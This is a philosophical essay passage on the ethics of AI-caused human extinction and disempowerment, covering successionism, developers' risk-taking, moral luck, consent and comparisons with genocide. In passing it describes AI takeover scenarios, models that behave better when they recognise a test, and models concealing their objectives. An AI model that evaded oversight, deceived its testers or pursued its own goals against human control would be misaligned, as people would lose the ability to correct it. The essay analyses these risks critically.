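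The phrase "uniquely bad" also sets a high bar. In a world of eight billion, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. Someone who counts every death equally will choose the second only if they think the loss of humanity's future is worse than another 4.8 billion deaths, so a person could care a great deal about that future and still choose the first.

Later evidence fits this reading. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, repeated a simpler question from the 2019 research, though not the comparison between 80% and 100%. In 2019, 78% of 183 Americans had called extinction bad. In the new surveys, 69% and 66% of two American samples did so, as did 70% of a Chinese sample. Between 6% and 9% thought extinction would be good, and the rest thought it neither good nor bad. The strongest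 reasons participants gave for calling it bad included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. They also thought a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but tended to call both bad. These answers are closer to a further-loss view than the 2019 headline figure suggests.

People who think extinction is bad don't necessarily make preventing it their top priority. When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans to rank eight issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. None of these surveys compared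 an intended catastrophe with an accidental one, so they don't show how much the cause matters to the public.

### A duty to keep responsibility in the world

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas gave a different reason for preserving humanity. He observed that humans are the only creatures known to be able to take responsibility for what they do, so the moral point of view would disappear with them. He therefore proposed a new duty to act so that the effects of one's action do not destroy the future possibility of human life of this kind.

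Whether an act breaks the duty depends on its effects, so a person can break it without wishing any harm. An engineer who ended humanity by mistake would have done what Jonas forbids, though they might have a good excuse. The duty also doesn't depend on how many people the future contains, so a small population of responsible people would satisfy it, whereas a total utilitarian would always want more. And it seems to rule out the voluntary end to births, since even a free and painless choice would leave nobody capable of responsibility.

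An equivalence theorist will ask who could have a complaint about that, since in an empty world nobody fails in their duty or suffers from the failure. Jonas has to reply that the existence of responsible beings is valuable in itself. This is a further-loss view, so it won't persuade anyone who already rejects such views. But it does change what to look for in a successor to humanity. For Jonas, a blissfully happy AI would not be an adequate successor if it couldn't answer for what it does.

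### Replacement by AI

Some writers define humanity broadly enough to include such a successor. Nick Bostrom has used the word to mean intelligent life that originates on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill count as "human" any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Under either definition, an AI that counted as human could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction.

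There is a decent reason to define the word this way. People in a million years will probably not look much like people today, and if a future full of thinking, happy beings is good, it is hard to see why those beings must have human bodies. But under this definition, two people can both promise to prevent human extinction while wanting opposite futures.

In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintended omnicide, the robots insist that they are sentient, and they prosper as the last humans starve. If the robots are right, humanity in the broad sense has survived. If they are wrong, they keep trading with one another but nobody experiences any of it. A further-loss theorist might call the first outcome a terrible crime or accident followed by a promising future, and the second an almost total loss. But the humans die in both cases, and broadening the definition of "humanity" to include the robots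 does not help them.

People who welcome humanity's replacement by AI are called "AI successionists". Torres (2026) objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the name hides a larger group. Torres says this group rejects replacement by separate AI systems but wants the biological species to be replaced by transformed humans, whose minds have been merged with machines or uploaded to computers. Members of this group would presumably say that humanity had survived, but someone who stayed biological might see little difference between being replaced by transformed humans and being replaced by AI.

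The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks attacks the case for replacing humans with AI in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). His main target is total utilitarians, who care how much well-being there is and not who has it. If AI systems can feel pleasure, they might get more of it than humans do from the same energy, and they could vastly outnumber humans. Maximising well-being would then mean giving them everything, including what people need to live. Philosophers used to discuss such a "utility monster" as an absurdity that counts against utilitarianism. Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss it as a real possibility, under the name "super-beneficiary", and describe a compromise in which the machines get 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. Hendrycks thinks a utilitarian who had to choose would almost certainly give up the humans.

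This doesn't require anyone to want people dead. Hendrycks imagines that the public votes to keep humans in control. A utilitarian AI developer who sees the vote as a huge loss of future happiness releases a system that can override it, and accepts some risk that everyone will die. If everyone did die, the catastrophe would be unintended in the sense used so far, but the developer would have been reckless. *Eigenism* (2026) describes a more passive route, in which people who accept the argument for replacement do nothing while economic forces gradually reduce human influence.

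The best reply is that a utilitarian has strong reasons to want humans alive and in charge. Nobody knows whether AI systems will feel anything, or whether their lives would be good if they did. A system that escaped control would pursue whatever goal it had ended up with, and we have no reason to expect that goal to be anyone's happiness, even its own. The system might not last, either. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates existential threats for the species that has it, and that even a well-aligned AI would inherit this weakness. A utilitarian who takes these doubts seriously would be foolish to replace a civilisation that certainly contains conscious beings with one that may contain none.

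An unwelcome conclusion does not refute impartiality, since slave owners once found its conclusions unwelcome too. Hendrycks favours an alternative called Eigenism, which weights each person's concern for others by how closely connected they are. This fits how parents feel about their children, but it also seems to give distant strangers a weaker claim, which is odd for an ethics meant to protect the whole species.

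Still, the reply relies on uncertainty, which could shrink. If it became clear that AI systems were conscious, happy and durable, a strict total utilitarian forced to choose between them and humanity would have to let humanity die out. Hendrycks is right to press this objection, but it is an objection to total utilitarianism in particular. Someone can give weight to the interests of AI systems, or grieve for the loss of the future, and still think that killing people violates their rights, however happy their replacements are.

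Hendrycks's evidence that such views endanger the public is weaker. It includes Critch's guess that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. It also includes friendships and marriages between AI company staff and leading effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible). Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people named in the essay would endorse extinction. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes the related complaint that the movement is too open to handing the future to AI.

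### Catastrophes that kill nobody

Kulveit and colleagues regard the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, like extinction. Surveys sometimes combine the two. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A respondent could have been thinking almost entirely of deaths or almost entirely of the loss of control, which are bad for quite different reasons.

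Suppose that AI systems run every government, everyone is well fed and amused, and no human decision can change anything important. Many people would say that something has gone wrong, but it is hard to say what if only pleasure and pain matter. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) identifies a deeper loss, that of humanity's ability to set its own goals, as people have largely done throughout history, even when they believed that the goals came from God.

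This case differs from past regimes because it is permanent. Most people in history had no say in how their rulers governed them, and nobody calls that an existential catastrophe, but those regimes ended, often because their subjects overthrew them or because the rulers needed something from them. A comfortable population that can never again correct its rulers depends on them staying benevolent forever.

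Even if people had voted for the arrangement, an equivalence theorist can consistently object to it if they think self-government matters to the people who lack it. They can accept a voluntary end to births because no later generation would suffer from the choice, but a voluntary surrender of self-government would affect later generations who never agreed to it and can't undo it.

Whether comfortable disempowerment is worse than mass death also depends on the theory. Most equivalence theorists would probably consider the starvation case, with its billion deaths, worse. A further-loss theorist might consider disempowerment worse if the survivors of the famine could rebuild a free society, though that would be hard to say to a starving person.

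### Is "artificial evil" a separate kind?

Theologians and philosophers traditionally divide evil into moral evil, such as torture, which comes from human agency, and natural evil, such as an earthquake, which doesn't. In 2001, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders proposed a third kind, *artificial evil*, for harm that autonomous artificial agents produce. Their examples came from software. They also tried to define evil formally as a kind of "entropy", by which they meant the destruction or corruption of information. On this account, a program can do or suffer evil even if no conscious being is involved.

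If they are right that entropy, meaning the loss of information, is bad in itself, human extinction could be bad even with nobody left to mind, because so much knowledge and culture would decay. But on this view, wiping an unimportant database would also be a small evil, and most people will find it easier to believe that information matters because of what it does for someone.

One can use the category of "artificial evil" without accepting that theory. It seems to fit the security-testing agent discussed earlier, whose damage is bad although perhaps nobody acted wrongly. Calling the damage "artificial evil" adds to "bad but not wrong" that its source is a machine, which people can inspect, redesign or switch off. Floridi and Sanders later argued similarly that an artificial agent can be accountable for harm, and that people can modify or delete it, even if it isn't morally responsible.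 This is useful for preventing a repetition, but it describes the remedy and doesn't change the moral judgement.

The term "artificial evil" can also mislead. An observer who knew only that Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg might have called her death an artificial evil, but the engineering failures suggest that people were responsible. Investigators would have to rule out recklessness and negligence before using the term, and by then they could already call the harm "bad but not wrong".

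The starvation case fits the category even less, since no single artificial agent causes the famine. Famine used to be a standard example of natural evil, but people now know enough about storing and distributing food to prevent most famines, so they often blame governments for letting them happen. Something similar could happen with disasters caused by AI as people learn to foresee them.

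## Risking everyone's lives without meaning to kill

In the starvation case, most of the people who caused the famine had little idea what they were doing. But several leaders of the big AI companies have publicly warned that advanced AI might kill everyone. They keep building it because they hope it will do enormous good, or because they would rather build it themselves than leave it to a rival. The catastrophe may never happen, so if they are acting wrongly, it must be because they are taking the risk.

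Häggström (2025) begins *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* by imagining that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge starts to lift. The driver asks the three of you whether to try jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse. A passenger with forty years left to live would lose nearly five months of life, on average, to save five minutes.

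Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the company's GPT-5 model. Altman had no reliable figure for the chance of disaster, he had eight billion lives at stake instead of four, and, unlike the driver, he didn't ask first. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman more reason for restraint. The point about stakes is open to doubt, because AI's benefits could also be much larger than saving five minutes. A fairer comparison might give the driver a better reason to jump, such as a passenger having a heart attack.

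Häggström finds one case before AI of people risking everyone's lives. Physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and judged this outcome very unlikely, though their report called further work on the subject "highly desirable". The project set off the bomb in July 1945 without complete certainty that the atmosphere would not ignite. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report described the model as "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and also called for further research.

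### Good intentions and side effects

Philosophers have long asked when a person may cause serious harm as a by-product of doing good. The traditional answer is the doctrine of double effect, which they usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* includes a 1949 version by Joseph Mangan with four conditions:

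1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

Plausible versions also require the person to keep the harm as small as possible. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that this includes accepting some extra risk, or giving up some of the benefit, to spare the victims.

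A well-meaning developer passes the first three conditions fairly easily. Releasing software is a neutral act. A critic could describe it as endangering eight billion people without their consent, but that would assume what the rest of the test is meant to settle. The developer doesn't want anyone to die and would be relieved if the system turned out to be safe. A developer who looked forward to AI replacing humanity would fail this condition, but few people admit to that. If the system cures diseases, it does so through its intelligence, so the deaths would contribute nothing to the cures.

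The third condition is harder to apply to a developer who says that the world is already in danger and that powerful AI is the best protection. Such a developer resembles a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The surgeon doesn't intend the patient's death, but does intend to expose the patient to the risks of surgery to avoid a greater risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on double effect concludes that the doctrine can't explain why such operations are permissible. A better explanation is that the operation improves the patient's chances and the patient has usually agreed to it. The developer would have to show that building powerful AI improves humanity's chances too, and the developer hasn't asked for humanity's consent.

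Most of the difficulty is in the fourth condition. A doctor may not treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the doctor intends only to relieve the pain, because relieving that pain is far too weak a reason to cause the patient's death. In the Catholic tradition, judging proportion includes asking how bad the harm would be and how certain it is. A catastrophe caused by AI could hardly be worse but may well not happen, and the doctrine doesn't say how to weigh its severity against its uncertainty. Critics object more generally that if some other principle has to settle what counts as a good enough reason, all the justification comes from that principle.

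The duty to minimise harm is more definite. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, proposed a precaution in November 2026. Companies would stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its methods and race ahead. He thinks the security work would take months, possibly six to twelve, and admits that few people share his view. But if he is right, a developer who refuses to wait fails this duty, however large the benefits.

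### Whether intentions affect what is permissible

Double effect rests on the idea that what a person intends can make an act wrong. The usual example is two bomber pilots fighting in a just war. In the version that McMahan (2009) discusses in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, both drop the same bombs on the same military facility and kill the same children in the hospital next door. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility. The terror bomber wants to frighten the enemy into surrendering by killing the children, and bombs the facility only because that makes an explosion big enough to kill them. Defenders of double effect say that only the tactical bomber may drop the bombs.

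The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asks what we would tell a pilot who wanted to know in advance whether the raid was permissible. It would be very odd to reply that it depends on what he would intend, as if he should settle the question by "looking inward". The reasons for and against the raid are facts about the war, the facility and the children. T. M. Scanlon develops a similar objection in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, using Thomson's case of a doctor who hates her patient. The patient is dying in great pain and wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. If a kind doctor may give it to him, so may this one. Her pleasure at his death is a serious fault in her, but he shouldn't have to wait for another doctor because of it.

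Scanlon holds that people use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how someone decided, and that intentions matter mainly for the criticism. Two companies might release identical AI systems with identical risks, one led by a founder who wants to cure cancer and the other by a founder who wants to be the most powerful person in history. On Scanlon's view, their motives alone can't make one release permissible and the other impermissible, though the second founder is clearly the worse person.

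McMahan replies that the terror bomber might instead be asking whether he may drop the bombs *for that reason*, and that the answer to this question is no. McMahan also draws on Warren Quinn's idea that people have a stronger right against intended harm than against merely foreseen harm. Frances Kamm objects that victims have no right that a bomber act only for good reasons, since his reasons make no difference to what happens to them.

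McMahan answers with an example. A murderer is about to kill an innocent man. You could save the man only by suffering several broken bones, so you are allowed not to. But his organs could save several other people, and the murderer might damage them, so you shoot the man in the head first. He would have died at the same time anyway, so he is no worse off, yet he still seems to have a right that you not kill him. If his rights can depend on whether you kill him or let him die, even when he is no worse off either way, perhaps they can also depend on what you intend.

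It's a good reply, but it does little to help the developer. McMahan notes that most people have thought a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, while few have thought a good intention can make an impermissible act permissible. So both sides can agree that a release too dangerous for a company with ordinary commercial motives is also too dangerous for one that wants to save the world.

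### Gamblers who get away with it

OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after Häggström dated his essay, and humanity survived. Anyone who thought the release was reckless now has to decide whether that outcome makes OpenAI less blameworthy.

Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. Most people accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, that we can judge people morally only for what depends on factors under their control. But they also blame a murderer more than someone whose intended victim happened to trip just as the bullet arrived. If two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and both sets of brakes fail, people likewise blame the driver who hits a child more than the one who hits no one. American law generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, although the Model Penal Code prescribes equal punishment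 for some attempts and completed crimes.

Michael Zimmerman offers a way to keep both intuitions. He argues that the driver who hits the child is responsible for *more*, because that driver caused a death, but that the two drivers are equally blameworthy. This seems right for AI as well. If two companies take the same unjustified risk with a billion lives and only one causes a catastrophe, that company is responsible for the deaths, but the other company's decision was just as bad.

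The case for judging people by the risk they took, rather than by how it turned out, is even stronger when the risk is extinction. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame its makers. People can only ever be blamed for risking extinction if it did not happen, so if we excused them for that reason, we would excuse everyone.

A good outcome is some evidence about how dangerous a gamble was, but it is weak evidence when the suspected risk is small. If each AI release carried a 2% chance of catastrophe, ten releases in a row would still pass safely about 82% of the time. A company that has made ten safe releases therefore can't infer much about the eleventh, especially if the eleventh is far more capable. The atmosphere didn't ignite in 1945, and physicists now know that it couldn't have, but the praise or blame that the physicists of 1945 deserved depends on what they had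 reason to believe then.

### How much risk is too much

Nobody can eliminate every risk, so Häggström asks what chance of killing everyone would be acceptable, and tries one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. The expected number is an average over many imaginary releases, in each of which either nobody dies or everybody does.

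He is reluctant to condemn the release on this sum alone, because such sums can give absurd results when the probabilities are tiny and the harms are vast. Nick Bostrom estimated on conservative assumptions that 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on Earth in the future. If we include them, the same one-in-a-million chance means ten billion expected deaths. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates include people in other galaxies or minds running on computers. With those figures, even a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup> can mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström suspects that anyone crossing a street has a greater chance than 10<sup>-30</sup> of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Someone who took the arithmetic literally could never cross a street, but staying at home must carry some tiny risk too.

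Decision theorists have argued about how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes since Pascal recommended believing in God for the sake of a small chance of infinite happiness. If we always multiply the probability by the stakes, far-fetched possibilities outweigh every ordinary reason. If we ignore probabilities below some cut-off, a slight difference in probability can determine whether a risk matters enormously or not at all. Häggström doesn't solve the problem, but he thinks the AI debate can avoid most of it. He puts the current risk from AI well into double-digit percentages. A 10% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 800 million expected deaths, even without counting future people. Someone who puts the risk at one in a billion disagrees with him about AI rather than about how to treat tiny probabilities.

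The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he would accept at most a 2% chance of human extinction in return for continued AI development. He calls the highest chance a person would accept their "Faust parameter". His is twice the taxi driver's risk, and it applies to all of humanity. He reasons that plenty of other things could wipe us out, and AI might save us from them. If those dangers add up to a 10% chance of extinction and AI would remove them all, taking a 2% risk improves everyone's odds.

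But that argument compares building AI now with never building it, when we could also wait, just as the taxi passengers could wait for the bridge to come down. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, waiting a year would lose about 60 million lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million expected lives. So even then, a year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk by that much, though not if it only gave a more careless developer time to catch up.

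A 2% limit also allows more total risk if each new model gets its own. Aaronson's figure, as Häggström presents it, covers AI development as a whole. If Altman treated it as the limit for GPT-5, he could presumably do the same for GPT-6, and other companies could follow. Häggström warns that after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If each release independently carries a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below half at the 35th.

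| Number of releases | Chance of survival at 2% risk each | Chance of survival at 0.1% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 82% | 99% |
| 35 | 49% | 97% |
| 100 | 13% | 90% |

To keep the total risk of 35 releases down to 2%, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700. The releases may not be independent. If the danger depends on a single unknown fact, such as whether current training methods produce deceptive systems, the risks overlap and the total is lower. But later models are more capable, so the risk per release could grow.

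None of these limits is much use to a company that can't measure the risk. Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers and thinks they have utterly failed to meet it. Testers can try only a small part of what users will do with a model, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. If a model is very good at manipulating people, the staff who test it are already in danger. Anthropic has since conceded part of this in the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, published in October 2026. As Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warned that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline.

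### Duties under risk

Some people think that no benefit can justify violating the duty not to kill. But Barrington (2023) points out in *Absolutist AI* that this duty doesn't specify how much *risk* of killing is allowed. Forbidding only acts that are certain to kill would permit far too much, including playing Russian roulette on a stranger, while forbidding any risk of killing would rule out driving to the supermarket.

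One response is to set a threshold and treat any smaller probability as zero. Barrington objects that this makes a small chance of killing a billion people no worse than the same chance of killing one. The threshold also causes problems when every available option carries a risk above it. The agent must then choose the least risky option, even if another is only slightly riskier and would cure billions of headaches.

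Barrington, who is mainly interested in rules for AI systems themselves, prefers to multiply the probability of death by the number of people at risk before rounding. Suppose we round expected deaths to the nearest hundredth. A drive with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone rounds to zero, so the driver may go. An AI release with the same chance of killing everyone comes to 800 expected deaths, so the duty forbids it. That seems about right. But a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction comes to 0.008 expected deaths, which rounds up to 0.01, so the duty would forbid that as well. Rounding more coarsely would avoid this result, but Barrington says the right degree of rounding depends on context, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

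Rounding also creates a loophole, because a person could split one large risk into many small ones that each round to zero. Barrington proposes rounding more finely for anyone who has already taken risks, so that they may take less additional risk. That could work for a single company with a long series of releases. It's less clear that the risks Google has already taken should reduce how much risk OpenAI may take.

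### Complaints before and after the event

Under Scanlon's contractualism, an act is permissible if it fits principles that no one could reasonably reject. In the usual form of the theory, contractualists compare the strongest complaint any one person has against a principle with the strongest complaint any one person has against the alternatives, so small complaints from many people don't add up to a large one.

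Contractualists disagree about whether to compare complaints before or after the outcome is known. Consider a vaccine that will spare a million children several weeks of illness but kill one of them, though nobody can tell which. Beforehand, each child has a one-in-a-million chance of dying and a good chance of benefiting, so no child has a strong complaint. Afterwards, one child is dead, and that child's complaint is far stronger than the complaint any other child would have had about a few weeks of illness. Judging afterwards therefore seems to forbid the vaccine, as well as building most roads. But judging beforehand might permit a lottery in which doctors experiment on the loser by force, as long as the research improved everyone's prospects.

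The risk of extinction is an awkward case for both methods. A one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying, which is about what a skier accepts for a day on the slopes. Beforehand, nobody has a serious complaint, and contractualists won't add up eight billion trivial ones, so they may object to this risk less than someone who counts 8,000 expected deaths. If they imagine the worst outcome instead, everyone has the gravest possible complaint and there are no survivors who benefited, which suggests that no chance of extinction is ever acceptable. A compromise is to discount each complaint by the chance that anyone will end up having it. But a new motorway will almost certainly kill someone, while an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone will almost certainly kill no one, so the compromise has the implication, which most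 people would find hard to believe, that the motorway is worse.

At 10% the choice of method matters much less, because someone facing a one-in-ten chance of death has a serious complaint even before anyone knows who will die. People with an incurable illness might gladly accept that risk for the chance of a cure. A healthy child would have little to gain and a whole life to lose, and could reasonably reject a principle that allowed imposing it. The patients would also have a strong complaint against a ban that left them to die. A contractualist has to decide which complaint is stronger, and many would say the child's, because failing to rescue someone is usually less objectionable than endangering someone else to rescue them.

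### Asking everyone

The taxi driver asked the passengers first. Doctors do the same before a dangerous operation, and the patient can say no. Häggström considers whether AI companies need this kind of informed consent from everyone they endanger, and raises a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If every affected person has a veto, one objector can block any large project, and the technological progress that has made people richer would stop. Without a veto, some people will bear the risk without having agreed to it. Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

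Häggström concludes that the medical model doesn't fit, but that companies still need collective consent through democratic politics. He thinks this requires elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and that neither condition is met. In the poll of American voters described earlier, far more people expected AI to drive humanity extinct than named it as a top issue, which suggests that such an election isn't coming soon.

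Democratic consent justifies a lot of ordinary risk. Governments build roads and power stations over the objections of some residents, and few people think this wrongs them, provided the risks are small and the objectors share in the benefits. It's less clear that a vote could authorise a large risk of death. Suppose two of the three taxi passengers vote to jump. Most people would think the third passenger's refusal should still settle the matter, or at least that the driver must let that passenger out first, which isn't possible when the risk is to everyone in the world.

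A national vote would exclude most of the people at risk. The leading American companies answer to the voters of a country with about 4% of the world's population, and those voters can't consent on behalf of Nigerians or Indians. Children, who have the most to lose, can't vote. Voters also couldn't give informed approval to every later model in a single election, so they would have to set a limit on the total risk and trust someone to track it.

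A ban would also affect people who never agreed to it, including patients who would gladly accept the risk. Hansson's dilemma therefore applies to stopping as well as to going ahead, and some collective decision is unavoidable. Democratic approval is probably the fairest way to decide, and it would give companies a real answer to the charge that they are deciding for everybody. But it works best for small risks that people share fairly. If the chance of killing everyone really is 10%, a majority vote might not be enough. A vote is also only worth holding if the companies would accept a refusal. Häggström cites polls suggesting that a silent majority, at least in Western countries, wants to slow down.

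### When insiders state the odds

Anyone who accuses a developer of recklessness has to show that the developer knew of the risk. That is often hard, but in 2026 several people in the AI industry gave their own estimates of the risk.

In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of helping to train models there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people want) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

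In November, Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". If development continues as fast as possible, he thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Christiano thinks many people would probably die, but a takeover in this sense is not the same as extinction. A week later he put the risk for the next year alone closer to 10% than 1%, and stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

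People who make statements like these, and any colleagues who hear them, can't use ignorance as an excuse. The figures are personal estimates that nobody can check, and they may be far too high, but someone who believed them and took the risk anyway would still deserve some blame. On Haji and Zimmerman's view, a developer who launched a harmless system while convinced that it had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would be blameworthy, like the person with the harmless virus in the earlier example.

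But these are estimates of the danger from all AI development, not from one company's next model. Perhaps Anthropic accounts for only a tenth of Hubinger's 10%, or about 1%. That would be the same as the taxi driver's risk, but imposed on eight billion people.

A high estimate also doesn't prove that the risk is *unjustified*. Someone who expects a disaster may work at an AI company to make it less likely, as Hubinger presumably does, and that isn't reckless. This defence is weaker for the people who decide how fast the company develops AI. They have to show that going ahead leaves people safer than stopping or slowing down would. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan may weaken their case more than his estimate does, because a company with a tested method for controlling superintelligence could argue that it had made the danger small. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano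 gives no single current approach better than even odds of working.

People shouldn't be able to avoid blame by keeping their risk estimates to themselves. An executive who privately believes the risk is 10% and says nothing is just as reckless as one who admits it, and is also hiding something the public needs to know. An executive who sincerely thinks the risk is negligible is not reckless, but may well be negligent if they have no good reasons for disagreeing with the many colleagues who have warned of it. Candour counts in a speaker's favour because people can't consent to a danger they haven't heard about.

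Warning people about a risk doesn't count as getting their permission to impose it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25% in 2023, and the company warns investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who finds that alarming can decline to buy the shares. Like passengers whose driver tells them the odds of a crash and then speeds up, everyone else has been warned of the danger but can't opt out of it.

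## Comparisons with genocide and mass murder

The expected deaths from a one-in-ten risk of extinction come to more than a hundred times the number of Jews whom the Nazis murdered. People who believe the risk from AI is that high sometimes compare its developers to the perpetrators of genocide. Others give that role to the AI itself. Either way, the comparison usually depends on an argument like this one:

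1. What makes genocide so terrible is mainly the number of people it kills.
2. An AI catastrophe would kill at least as many.
3. Anyone who causes such a catastrophe, or knowingly risks it, therefore does something about as bad as genocide.
4. The rest of us should condemn and resist them accordingly.

The argument depends on the premise that the number of deaths is what makes genocide special, but lawyers and philosophers don't usually explain it that way. Without that premise, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the catastrophe happens and the death toll is beyond dispute.

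### What genocide means in law

The Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944, partly in response to the Holocaust. The United Nations' *Definitions of Genocide and Related Crimes* gives the definition that states agreed in the 1948 Genocide Convention. A person commits genocide by doing any of five things to a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in order to destroy it, wholly or partly, "as such". The five are killing members of the group, seriously harming them in body or mind, imposing living conditions designed to destroy the group physically, preventing births within it, and forcibly moving its children to another group.

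Lawyers call the aim of destroying the group *special intent*. The perpetrator must want the group's physical destruction, so wanting to scatter its members or erase its culture is not enough. The perpetrator must also pick the victims because they belong to the group. The Convention does not protect political groups, so murdering every communist in a country would not count as genocide. Genocide requires no minimum number of deaths, but the part of the group that the perpetrator means to destroy must be substantial.

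Special intent is hard to prove, and judges disagreed about it in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice case on the Myanmar army's 2017 attacks on the Rohingya minority. AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026) describes the ruling as the court's first to condemn a state for genocide. The judges looked for signs of intent in discriminatory laws, hate speech, the selection of Rohingya villages, sexual violence, attacks on children, and how large and systematic the operations were. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports that the judges voted nine to six and that the court estimated at least 10,000 people were killed. The dissenting judges thought that Myanmar might have wanted to drive the Rohingya out or punish them collectively. Genocidal intent has to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but Klamberg points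 out in *The Only Reasonable Inference* (2026) that it need not be the perpetrator's only intent.

A prosecutor in the starvation case would have very little evidence of genocidal intent. The Convention covers starvation, but only if someone imposed it to destroy a group. The firms' desire for profit wouldn't rule out that intent, since a state can exterminate a people in order to take its land. But that desire would explain everything the firms did, and nothing else in the case suggests that they wanted to destroy anyone.

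The pathogen case may not be genocide either, so "mass murder" is the safer description. Its plotters want to kill most people regardless of nation, race or religion, and humanity is not on the Convention's list of protected groups. The tribunal that reached the first genocide conviction, against the Rwandan mayor Jean-Paul Akayesu, read the list as covering all "stable and permanent groups", according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Introduction to the Definition of Genocide*. Humanity arguably fits that description, but later judges have mostly not followed that reading.

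### What philosophers think is distinctive

Lemkin saw nations and ethnic groups as the building blocks of humanity, so he thought destroying one impoverishes everybody. In *Genocide and Social Death* (2003), the philosopher Claudia Card argued that the special evil of genocide is the loss of the relationships, including those between generations, that give people an identity and make their lives meaningful. A survivor who has lost all of them suffers what she called social death.

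Altman (2011), in *Genocide and Crimes Against Humanity*, rejects Lemkin's model and treats genocide as an extreme form of direct, intentional discrimination. The intent must guide the violence, but not every killer needs to share it, and perhaps only the leaders will.

These views differ on how closely an AI catastrophe would resemble genocide. Human extinction would destroy every people at once, with all their languages and traditions, so Lemkin's and Card's accounts both suggest that even accidental extinction would involve much of what makes genocide terrible. On Altman's account the resemblance is slight, because a disaster that kills everyone alike singles nobody out. Even a disaster that mainly harmed poor countries would be at most indirect discrimination, unless someone had chosen those victims.

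People who find the comparison compelling and people who find it offensive may agree about all the facts. The first group is thinking about what disappears from the world, and the second about how the killers regard their victims.

### Feature by feature

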